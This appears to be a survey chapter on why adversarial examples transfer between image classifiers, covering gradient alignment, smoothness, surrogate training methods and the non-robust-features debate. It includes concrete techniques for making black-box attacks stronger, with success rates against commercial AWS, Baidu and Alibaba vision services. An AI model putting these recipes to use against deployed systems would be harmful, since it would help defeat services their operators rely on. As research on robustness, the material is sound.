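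Under this definition, an attack transfers if both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. Transfer fails if the surrogate misclassifies the original (with probability *r*ₛ, its error rate), the target misclassifies the original (*r*ₜ, its error rate), the attack fails on the surrogate (*a*, the attack's failure rate), or the target still classifies the perturbed image correctly. The probability of success is therefore at least 1 minus the sum of these four probabilities.

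The gradients limit the remaining probability. For each image, a model has a threshold, which is how far the perturbation must reach along that model's gradient before the prediction changes. Let *c*ₛ be the surrogate's lowest threshold over all images and *c*ₜ the target's highest, both adjusted for curvature. A perturbation that fools the surrogate has reached at least *c*ₛ along the surrogate's gradient. Its reach along the target's gradient can be shorter by at most ε√(2 − 2*R*), where *R* is now the lowest cosine over all images and √(2 − 2*R*) is the distance between two unit vectors at that angle. If the remaining reach is at least *c*ₜ, the perturbation fools the target too. Turning this into a probability gives

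$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\;\ge\;1-a-r_s-r_t-\frac{\varepsilon(1+a)-(1-a)\big(c_s-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2R}\big)}{\varepsilon-c_t}$$

provided that ε is larger than *c*ₜ. The surrogate's threshold is

$$c_s=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}J_s(x+\delta,y')-J_s(x,y)-\tfrac12\bar\sigma_s\varepsilon^2}{\|\nabla_x J_s(x,y)\|_2}$$

where σ̄ₛ is the surrogate's largest curvature over all images. The target's threshold has the same form, but with a plus sign before the curvature term and a maximum over images in place of the minimum. Curvature in the surrogate therefore lowers *c*ₛ and weakens the bound.

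If the attack always fools the surrogate (*a* = 0) and *c*ₜ is zero, the bound reduces to *c*ₛ/ε − *r*ₛ − *r*ₜ − √(2 − 2*R*). In an example with ε = 1 and *R* = 0.9, both models have error rates of 0.05. At the image with the lowest threshold, the surrogate's loss gap is 2 and its gradient has length 2. With a curvature of 0.2, *c*ₛ is 0.95 and the bound guarantees transfer on at least 40% of images. With a curvature of 1, *c*ₛ falls to 0.75 and the guarantee to 20%. If *R* drops to 0.5, the bound is negative in both cases and guarantees nothing.

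That last case is the realistic one. The threshold *c*ₛ cannot exceed ε, because the attack has to fool the surrogate within the budget. Unless *c*ₜ is negative, the bound can be positive only if *R* is above 0.5 on every image. The paper measured an average cosine of 0.141 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 with standard training on CIFAR-10. The bound therefore shows whether each factor should raise or lower transfer, but it cannot predict a success rate for networks like these, so experiments are needed to show whether smoothness matters in practice.

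### Adversarial training with a growing budget

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* tested adversarial training budgets, measured in Euclidean distance, from 0.01 to 1 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 for ImageNette. Transfer success rose as the training budget grew from zero, peaked and then fell. The best training budget varied with the dataset and the transfer attack's budget.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers attacked three commercial image-recognition services with examples made on the ImageNette surrogates. The table gives untargeted success rates, in percent, at two max-norm attack budgets.

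| Surrogate training | AWS, 8/255 | AWS, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 53.8 | 18.6 | 52.2 |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 9.6 | 24.0 | 38.2 | 60.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 53.4 | 15.6 | 60.0 |

The surrogate trained with a budget of 1 did better than the one trained with a budget of 5 in every column. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer to such services, but if transfer rises and then falls as the budget grows, the overall correlation can easily be close to zero.

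The paper explains the rise by smoothness. The loss that adversarial training minimizes is the ordinary loss plus the extra loss that a perturbation can cause. If the training image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the extra loss comes mainly from curvature:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}J(x+\delta,y)-J(x,y)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

Adversarial training therefore penalizes curvature, and doubling the budget quadruples the penalty. Consistent with this, the measured average curvature dropped steeply over the small training budgets and then leveled off, because the models were already very smooth.

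Gradient alignment with the targets declined gradually as the training budget grew. Transfer improves at small budgets because the surrogate becomes much smoother and loses little alignment. At large budgets, smoothness barely increases while alignment keeps falling, so transfer gets worse. Demontis and colleagues' rule that more regularized surrogates transfer better would predict only the improvement at small budgets.

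### Data augmentation

The paper's hypothesis is that adversarial training reduces alignment because the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the target does. Natural images fill only a small region of the space of possible pixel values, and many perturbed images lie outside it. A larger training budget moves the surrogate's data further from the target's, and the gradients of the two models diverge.

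If that is right, other changes to the training data should reduce alignment too. The researchers trained surrogates with four common kinds of data augmentation, each at five strengths. These methods alter the training images or labels to improve accuracy. Mixup blends two images and their labels, Cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match, Cutout hides part of the image, and label smoothing gives some of the correct label's probability to the other classes.

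Mixup, Cutmix and label smoothing greatly reduced alignment on both datasets. Cutout reduced it slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNette, where the surrogates started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. The first three methods all alter the labels, which suggests that changing the labels affects the gradient more than changing only the pixels does.

The next table shows the effects on transfer, along with results for methods that penalize gradients. The target is always a VGG-16 with standard training, the attack budget is 8/255, and the augmentations are at their strongest. Within each dataset, all surrogates have the same architecture. Figures are percentages.

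| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 transfer | ImageNette test accuracy | ImageNette transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 71.4 | 96.7 | 28.7 |
| Mixup | 96.1 | 27.6 | 97.6 | 11.5 |
| Cutmix | 95.9 | 15.7 | 97.7 | 8.9 |
| Cutout | 95.8 | 53.1 | 97.0 | 25.1 |
| Label smoothing | 94.4 | 46.8 | 98.0 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial training | 94.3 | 82.7 | 96.0 | 52.1 |
| Input gradient penalty | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 62.5 |
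| Jacobian penalty | 94.5 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 68.5 |
| Weight gradient penalty | 92.8 | 87.1 | 97.1 | 33.3 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | 95.2 | 94.1 | 97.5 | 58.7 |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 76.6 |

Every augmentation in the table lowered transfer, although most raised test accuracy. On both datasets, CutMix gave one of the most accurate surrogates and the worst transfer.

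Label smoothing can make a surrogate smoother but less transferable. It lowered curvature on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it also cut the cosine similarity with a standard VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.047. The loss of alignment evidently outweighed the gain in smoothness. The other augmentations mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, so reduced smoothness and weaker alignment both hurt transfer. On ImageNette, their effect on smoothness was inconsistent.

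Mixup also shows that alignment alone does not always predict which surrogate transfers better. When the researchers trained the target with Mixup too, the Mixup surrogate's gradient had a cosine of 0.160 with the target's, compared with 0.038 for the standard surrogate. Yet the standard surrogate fooled the target 69.3% of the time and the Mixup surrogate only 54.4%. This is likely because the Mixup surrogate's loss is rougher, so its gradient becomes a poor guide as the attack moves away from the original image, where the cosine was measured.

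### Penalizing gradients during training

Unlike augmentation and adversarial training, a gradient penalty can make a model smoother without changing the training data, so it tests the effect of smoothness more directly. The researchers used four methods, limiting the strength of each to keep test accuracy above 90%. The input gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss for the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. The Jacobian penalty does the same for the gradients of the network's class scores, and the weight gradient penalty does so for the loss's gradient with respect to the network's parameters. SAM minimizes the highest loss found within a small distance of the current parameters, so it favors flat regions of the parameter space.

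All four made the surrogates smoother, and the two input-side penalties did so most strongly and consistently. The paper cites a theory that the effect of regularizing the parameters carries over to the inputs, and its results show that this happens but that the effect is small and unstable.

The input gradient penalty comes closest to changing smoothness alone. In the CIFAR-10 measurements, it left the cosine with the standard VGG-16 almost unchanged, at 0.139, but transfer to that architecture rose from 71.4% to 93.2%. The surrogate's accuracy fell by almost two points. At an attack budget of 4/255, the penalized surrogate transferred better than the standard one to three targets but worse to DenseNet-121 (63.7% versus 70.7%). At 8/255 and 16/255, it transferred better to all four.

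On CIFAR-10, SAM gave better transfer than the input gradient penalty in 11 of 12 combinations of target and attack budget, and better transfer than the Jacobian penalty also in 11 of 12. SAM smooths the loss less than these input-side penalties do, so smoothness alone does not explain this result. On ImageNette the order reversed, and SAM did worse than the input gradient penalty in 11 of 12 combinations and worse than the Jacobian penalty in all 12.

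SAM also improves alignment. Its cosine with the standard VGG-16 was 0.196, compared with 0.141 for standard training, and it aligned better with targets trained on each kind of augmented data. Some theoretical work treats SAM as an approximation to averaging over many plausible networks, so the researchers speculate that alignment improves because an attack on one SAM network may resemble an attack on an ensemble.

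Because SAM mainly improves alignment and the input-side penalties mainly improve smoothness, the researchers combined them. SAM with the Jacobian penalty gave a cosine of 0.219 and the highest transfer in the table on both datasets. An ordinary iterative attack on this surrogate transferred better than attacks that used momentum and random image transformations on the standard surrogate. Those techniques were designed to escape poor local maxima, and a smoother surrogate seems to have fewer of them. The researchers argue that it should therefore have a lower loss variance *V*, but they did not measure *V*.

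One experiment on ensembles supports the idea that these gains come from the particular function a network has learned. The researchers continued training SAM-trained networks with ordinary gradient descent at a high learning rate, saved copies along the way, and attacked all the copies together. At 4/255, success against ResNet-50 fell from 76.8% for the single SAM network to 70.8% for the ensemble, so attacking several surrogates did not make up for the worse training method. When they used SAM for the extra training too, success rose to 81.5%.

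These differences are large compared with the effects of size. On ImageNette, changing how a ResNet-50 surrogate was trained moved its transfer to VGG-16 from 8.9% to 76.6%. In Wu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the two surrogates in a family differed by at most about 16 points on any target outside that family. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different datasets and attacks, but it shows that published networks of different sizes can easily differ in transfer because their developers trained them differently.

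Developers usually train vision transformers on very large datasets and then fine-tune them with strong augmentation, including Mixup. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* compared a standard ViT-B/16 with one of the same size trained from scratch using SAM. The SAM version was less accurate (80.2% versus 84.5%), but it was the better surrogate on all six targets tested. At 16/255, it fooled DenseNet-121 69.9% of the time, against 37.6% for the standard version. The two models also differed in pretraining and augmentation, so the comparison does not isolate SAM's contribution. It does suggest that some transformer surrogates transfer weakly to convolutional networks partly because of how they are trained.

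### Measuring the joint effect

The researchers compared surrogates trained in all these ways to measure how well smoothness and alignment predict transfer, separately for each of eight targets (four per dataset) and three attack budgets. Together, the two properties explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in transfer success. Adding test accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate usually raised this by only a few percentage points. Accuracy correlated weakly with transfer, and often negatively at the largest budget.

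Alignment was the better single predictor in 22 of the 24 cases. The two exceptions were both on CIFAR-10 at the largest budget. As the budget increased on that dataset, the correlation with smoothness rose and the correlation with alignment fell. With ResNet-50 as the target, for example, the correlations at 4/255 were 0.54 for smoothness and 0.91 for alignment, and at 16/255 both were about 0.76. On ImageNette, smoothness also tended to matter more at larger budgets, but the correlation with alignment fell much less, and for some targets hardly at all.

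This trend fits the linear account, which is most accurate when the perturbation is small. However, all the surrogates on each dataset share one architecture, and many were trained with the same method at different strengths. The high percentages therefore show that the two properties summarize the effect of training well, but not that they would explain differences between small and large networks equally well.

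### Stopping training early

An even simpler way to change a surrogate without changing its size is to stop training it early. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a copy after each epoch. The surrogate would usually be the copy with the lowest validation loss, which came between epochs 80 and 89. They called an earlier copy with a higher validation loss undertrained, and compared attacks on both kinds at a max-norm budget of 0.05, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255.

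In a first test with two separately trained ResNet-18s, the best surrogates were those saved between epochs 20 and 40, and they transferred well to the target at almost every stage of its training. An iterative attack on the best undertrained ResNet-18 left a fully trained ResNet-18 target with 2.2% accuracy, against 22.4% for an attack on the fully trained surrogate. For a GoogLeNet target, the figures were 5.6% and 35.4%. The researchers chose the best epoch by its transfer results, which somewhat exaggerates the undertrained surrogate's advantage. But for all but one type of attack, the best epoch was the same for every target, so an attacker could find it with their own models.

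The advantage was smaller on ImageNet. For four of the five surrogate architectures, the undertrained copy beat the fully trained copy against all five targets. The largest gains came from DenseNet-121. Adversarial examples from its undertrained copy reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for the fully trained copy. With MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, the undertrained copy was better against two targets and worse against three.

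Gradient alignment explains only part of this. The cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients rose sharply after epoch 30, when the researchers cut the learning rate, and transfer improved at about the same time. But in many pairs the cosine fell little afterwards even though transfer got worse, so something else must account for the decline.

Miller and Vosoughi attribute the gain from undertraining to curvature. The estimated curvature of the loss around test images had a local minimum at the best epoch for every surrogate except MobileNetV2, which gained least from undertraining. They also compared a plain iterative attack with one that uses momentum. Momentum helps an attack move past local maxima, so it should help most when the loss is rough. Across epochs, the advantage of momentum correlated with curvature (0.86 on average). A regression on alignment, its square, curvature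 and the surrogate's architecture explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy after the attack.

ResNet-18 had the lowest curvature at every stage of training and was the best surrogate overall, although DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 both have fewer parameters in their standard versions. Among these five architectures, the number of parameters did not indicate which surrogate had the smoothest loss.

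Early stopping did not help when the researchers adversarially trained the models to be robust to iterative attacks. This is expected under the smoothness account, since such training already suppresses curvature. The result also means that the benefits of early stopping and adversarial training are probably not additive.

### Robust models as surrogates

If mild adversarial training helps and strong adversarial training hurts, transferability should depend on how robust the surrogate is. Reports disagree about the effect. *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarial examples from adversarially trained surrogates transfer better to every kind of target. *RobustBlack*, a benchmark of black-box attacks on defended models, found that examples from robust surrogates do worse against ordinary targets.

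*Defense That Attacks* uses four small surrogates to attack eight larger targets on 2,000 ImageNet images, with a standard and an adversarially trained version of each network. It reports the targets' accuracy on the adversarial examples, so lower accuracy means better transfer. Each figure below is an average over 32 pairs of models.

| Surrogate | Robust target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
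| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The robust targets averaged 64.3% accuracy on unmodified images and the standard targets 78.3%, so raw accuracy under attack exaggerates how vulnerable the robust targets are. Attacks between robust models removed 80% of the targets' starting accuracy, and attacks between standard models removed 58%. Robust surrogates removed 66% of the standard targets' starting accuracy, and standard surrogates removed 25% of the robust targets'. The four cases rank in the same order as they do by raw accuracy, and the difference between robust and standard surrogates is larger on robust targets.

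There is no real dispute that adversarially training the surrogate helps against robust targets. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* attacked a VGG-16 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.05. A standard ResNet-18 surrogate fooled it 22.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a surrogate trained the same way as the target. One of the paper's two combinations of SAM with an input-side penalty did better still. Training a surrogate to resemble the target makes its gradients more like the target's, as the alignment account predicts.

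The disagreement concerns standard targets, and the attack budget probably explains much of it. *Defense That Attacks* used a budget of 16/255 for its transfer attacks. In the results for the commercial services, the surrogate trained with a budget of 5 transferred worse than the standard surrogate to all three services at 8/255, but at 16/255 it transferred better to two and about equally well to the third. A study of strongly trained surrogates can therefore find that robustness helps or harms transfer, depending on the attack budget.

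The training budgets also differ, but are hard to compare. *Defense That Attacks* trained its robust models on ImageNet with a max-norm budget of 2/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 color image by 2/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 3. That is between the two ImageNette training budgets in the table of commercial services, 1 and 5. Training with a budget of 1 clearly helped, while training with a budget of 5 helped only at the larger attack budget. A modest advantage at 16/255 is about what one would expect from such models, and they might lose it at a smaller attack budget. Both findings can be explained without assuming that robust surrogates are always better or always worse.

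*Defense That Attacks* used MIG, an attack that averages the gradient over 20 images interpolated between a black image and the original, and adds momentum. Averaging usually helps rough surrogates most, which would tend to favor the standard surrogates, so the attack is unlikely to have created the robust surrogates' advantage.

Robustness can also weaken a surrogate's attacks. In all three pairs where the surrogate attacked a larger standard model from its own family, the standard surrogate was better than the robust one. The standard DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while the robust version reduced it to 12.0%. Target accuracy was 14.4% with the standard surrogate and 22.9% with the robust one for the EfficientNet pair, and 33.9% and 39.5% for the transformers. The robust surrogate was better in 27 of the other 29 pairs with a standard target. Two networks with similar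 designs may have similar gradients when both have standard training, and adversarial training of just one of them would then remove that advantage. Networks with unrelated designs have less gradient alignment to lose, so the benefit of added smoothness can more easily outweigh the loss.

The paper attributes the better transfer to features that robust models share, a claim that belongs with the explanation based on non-robust features. As evidence, it compares which pixels matter most to robust and standard networks and illustrates the comparison with example images. This comparison does not test whether smoothness or alignment explains the same results.

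All four surrogates are small (3.5 to 8.1 million parameters), so the study cannot show an effect of surrogate size. EfficientNet-B0 was the best of the four against standard targets, with or without adversarial training, but the other three differ from it in architecture as well as slightly in size. Testing the effect of size would require small and large surrogates from the same family, each trained at several adversarial budgets, because the best budget for transfer may change with network size.

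## Non-robust features shared across models

Gradient alignment and smoothness describe when a perturbation transfers, but neither explains why separately trained networks with different architectures should have aligned gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the cause is in the data, because ordinary images contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can reverse. Training for accuracy does not discourage networks from using these patterns, so two networks trained on similar images are likely to learn some of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses those shared patterns fools both networks.

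### Useful and robustly useful features

The definitions assume two classes, with a label *y* of +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation from an allowed set Δ(*x*):

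$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

In an invented example based on a two-class model that Ilyas and colleagues analyze, each image consists of two numbers and has a label *y* of +1 or −1. The first number averages *y* with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.2*y* with a standard deviation of 0.1. After scaling, the first number's correlation with the label is 1/√2 = 0.71, and the second's is 0.2/√0.05 = 0.89. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.3 can move either number 0.3 against the label, which lowers the first correlation to 0.49 and the second to −0.45. The second number is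 therefore a non-robust feature, although it predicts the label better without an attack.

The most accurate classifier for these data weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 20. A typical positive image, (1, 0.2), scores 1 + 4 = 5. The attack changes almost only the second number, moving the image to about (0.99, −0.10), and the score falls to about −1. Because the classifier's weights depend on the data rather than the training run, a second classifier trained on plenty of fresh images would learn nearly the same weights, and the same perturbation would fool it. In the linear formula, the cosine between the two gradients would be close to 1 because both models rely on the same non-robust feature.

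### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels look wrong. They first trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way. For each training image, they then chose a wrong class, perturbed the image until the ResNet-50 assigned it to that class, and relabeled it with that class. On CIFAR-10, they limited each perturbation to a Euclidean norm of 0.5, so a cat relabeled "deer" still looks like an ordinary cat. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on only these images and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

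The researchers made two versions of the data. In one, they picked each image's new class at random. In the other, they used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled a deer and every dog a frog. The second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, sorts ImageNet's animals into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives the new network's accuracy on the unmodified test images, in percent.

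| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Images perturbed toward a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Images perturbed toward the next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The new network's 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images means that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the class they were aimed at. If the perturbations had exploited quirks of the first ResNet-50 that had nothing to do with real deer or frogs, the new network could still have learned to connect each quirk with its label, since little else in the random version predicts the label. But ordinary test images do not contain those quirks, so the network would have done no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

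The same thing happens in the two-number example. The perturbed image (0.99, −0.10) now has a negative label. Its first number still looks like that of a positive image, but its second has the sign typical of negative images. A classifier that learned to use the second number would be right on about 98% of unperturbed images.

Gabriel Goh pointed out a weakness of the random version in a published discussion of the paper. A small perturbation can also push robust features slightly toward the new class, so that they weakly predict the new label. Ilyas and colleagues' own control shows that a network can learn from this signal. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features, a network trained on the random version reached 25.2% accuracy.

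*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains how the next-class version deals with this problem. There, the visible content of each image is consistently associated with the wrong label, and a small perturbation is too weak to reverse that association. A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore call an ordinary cat a deer. A new network trained with perturbations from the adversarially trained control behaved this way, scoring 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% when the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels. Another, trained with perturbations from the standard ResNet-50, scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones, so it relied more on the perturbations than on what a person would see.

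In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) interpreted the result as distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one from labels that match the old one's predictions. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works when its architecture is different. If it is copying features instead, those features must be useful, as they had hypothesized, because a network that copied useless features would not classify new images correctly.

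Ilyas et al. (2019) removed non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training data by generating images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. A ResNet-50 trained on these images in the standard way classified 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly, and 48.2% under a white-box attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.25. Standard training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Vulnerability thus depends partly on which predictive patterns are in the data, and a network's capacity could affect its vulnerability by determining which of those patterns it can learn.

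### Architectures that learn the same features

If shared features cause transfer, a network that learns easily from ResNet-50's perturbations should also be easy to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a standard ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained the same architectures on ordinary data and attacked them with adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from the next-class images, the more often the adversarial examples fooled its normally trained version. The same held for targeted attacks.

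This is the most direct test of whether the account explains transfer, but it has only five data points, one for each architecture. It also cannot distinguish between two explanations for the trend. An architecture might use the same brittle patterns as ResNet-50, or it might rely more on brittle patterns of every kind, which would make it easier to fool with any attack. Dividing each transfer rate by the white-box success rate on the same target would help distinguish these explanations. Because the architectures differ in design as well as size, the trend also does not show whether a larger network learns more of ResNet-50's features than a smaller one of the same family.

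### Perturbations that teach nothing

Not every successful perturbation contains shared features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. His attack on a network *f* pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class *t* while keeping ten other networks *f*ᵢ correct:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]$$

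All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights. He measured how often the attack made *f* choose class *t*, and how often the same image made a newly trained ResNet-18 outside the group of ten also choose *t*. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both an ordinary attack and his own. All figures are percentages.

| Budget | Attack | Success on *f* | Transfer | New network, true labels | New network, shifted labels |
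|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm, 8/255 | Ordinary | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Max norm, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Euclidean, 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Euclidean, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network as reliably as ordinary ones but hardly transferred. The new network also learned nothing useful from them. It learned to associate the images' visible content with the shifted labels, so it got almost every true label wrong. This also counts against the distillation reading, because these images' labels match the original network's predictions too.

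Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are "bugs" in this sense. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability. They also see the result as support for their account of transfer, because removing the transferable part of the perturbation removed the part a network could learn from. That inference seems right for ResNet-18s, but it doesn't show how much of what ResNet-18s learn in common other architectures and sizes also learn.

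Nakkiran's results with the ordinary attack weaken the original claim that networks prefer non-robust features. At the max-norm budget, the new network matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones (40.4% versus 23.7%), so it relied mostly on visible content. The network in the original experiment matched the true labels more often. The two experiments used different networks and budgets, so how strongly networks prefer non-robust features depends on the setup.

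He also objects to the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that has the same value on every image that could occur in the data but a reversed value on slightly perturbed images. This second function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features, even one with no intrinsic weakness. The formal definition therefore cannot predict transfer unless we also know which functions a given network tends to learn. The objection does not affect the relabeling experiments, which show what networks learn.

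Nakkiran designed a task to show that vulnerability need not come from the data. The classifier must tell all-black from all-white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear classifier can solve the task even when every pixel moves by 0.9. When a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its predictions on almost every test image. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

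Nakkiran describes the gradient as the sum of a part that points toward real features of the other class and a random part that does not. An ordinary attack follows both. Under this description, the first part transfers, while the random part uses up some of the perturbation budget. A complex surrogate that has fitted noise would have a larger random part, so the overfitting and non-robust feature explanations can both be true, each accounting for a different part of the gradient.

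### Fooling one model and sparing another

An attacker can also choose which networks a perturbation fools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, maximized the loss of the networks they wanted to attack minus the loss of those they wanted to protect. On ImageNet, an ordinary attack on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 99.87% of the time and DenseNet-121 51.31% of the time. The modified attack fooled ResNet-50 99.56% of the time and DenseNet-121 0.19% of the time. When the attackers had to train their own copies of the networks, the lowest success rate on a protected network was 5.26%.

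They also trained a small network to predict, from a perturbation alone, whether it would fool both of two other models, only the first, only the second, or neither. Predictors trained separately for each image class were right 91% to 92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Perturbations therefore contain detectable signs of which models they will fool.

Wang and colleagues take this to mean that each network learns some features that others do not. The experiment is consistent with that but does not show that the patterns help classify ordinary images. Perturbations like Nakkiran's, which exploit quirks of one network, could also be recognizable. The relabeling test would settle this. If the patterns specific to one network are genuine features, a new network of the same architecture should be able to learn from them.

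### How many features ordinary networks share

The relabeling experiments do not show whether the brittle patterns are accidents of the dataset, such as a faint texture that happens to accompany photographs of ships, or small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. To test this, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained classifiers on relabeled images so that they learned mainly non-robust features. They then tested the classifiers on images rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than guessing.

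On CIFAR-10, the classifiers trained on randomly relabeled images got 21% to 23% of the rebuilt images right, against 10% for guessing. Classifiers trained with a fixed permutation of the labels, which rules out leaked robust features, got only 11% to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%, the first group got 24% to 31% and the second got 22% to 24%. Some non-robust features are therefore connected to meaningful patterns, though the evidence on CIFAR-10 is thin. Models trained on different photographs of the same objects could then share non-robust features even if their datasets had no accidental patterns in common.

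Targeted attacks are a stricter test of how much two ordinary networks share than untargeted ones, because producing a particular wrong label requires the target to use the same patterns in the same way as the surrogate, whereas any disruption of the target's features may produce some wrong label. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made targeted examples on ResNet-50s with a max-norm budget of 16/255 and tested them on a range of ImageNet networks. Some of the ResNet-50s had standard training and others had adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 or 1.

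The table shows how often the target predicted the attacker's class, in percent. The first column uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The others use a loss that directly raises the network's score for the attacker's class. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

| Target | Standard, cross-entropy | Standard, class score | Budget 0.1, class score | Budget 1, class score |
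|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 10.4 | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| VGG-16 | 9.6 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 10.6 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.4 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.5 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| NASNetLarge | 13.1 | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 6.8 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 0.8 | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
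| CLIP | 0.1 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Mild adversarial training raised the success rate on all ten targets. Increasing the training budget from 0.1 to 1 lowered the success rate on all eight convolutional networks but raised it on both transformers. Among the convolutional targets, attacks from the standard ResNet-50 had the lowest success rate on ResNet-50 V2, a revised version of the same design, so a similar architecture does not guarantee that two networks use the same features.

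Springer and colleagues then compared the networks' internal features. They perturbed an image until its activations in the surrogate's second-to-last layer resembled those of an unrelated image, then measured how similar the two images' activations were in other networks. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average cosine similarity was 0.085 in EfficientNet-B4 and 0.066 in ViT. With a training budget of 0.1, these values rose to 0.237 and 0.195, and with a budget of 5 they fell back to 0.074 and 0.086. The researchers conclude that ordinary networks may share only a few, highly vulnerable features, whereas mildly robust networks learn features that overlap with those of every network tested. They suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use.

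This conflicts with the idea that any two networks learn broadly similar non-robust features, but shared features could still cause transfer. Reversing a few of them may be enough to make the target misclassify an input, even if it predicts a different wrong class from the surrogate. That would help explain why Liu and colleagues' targeted examples transferred much less often than their untargeted ones. A high untargeted transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same features.

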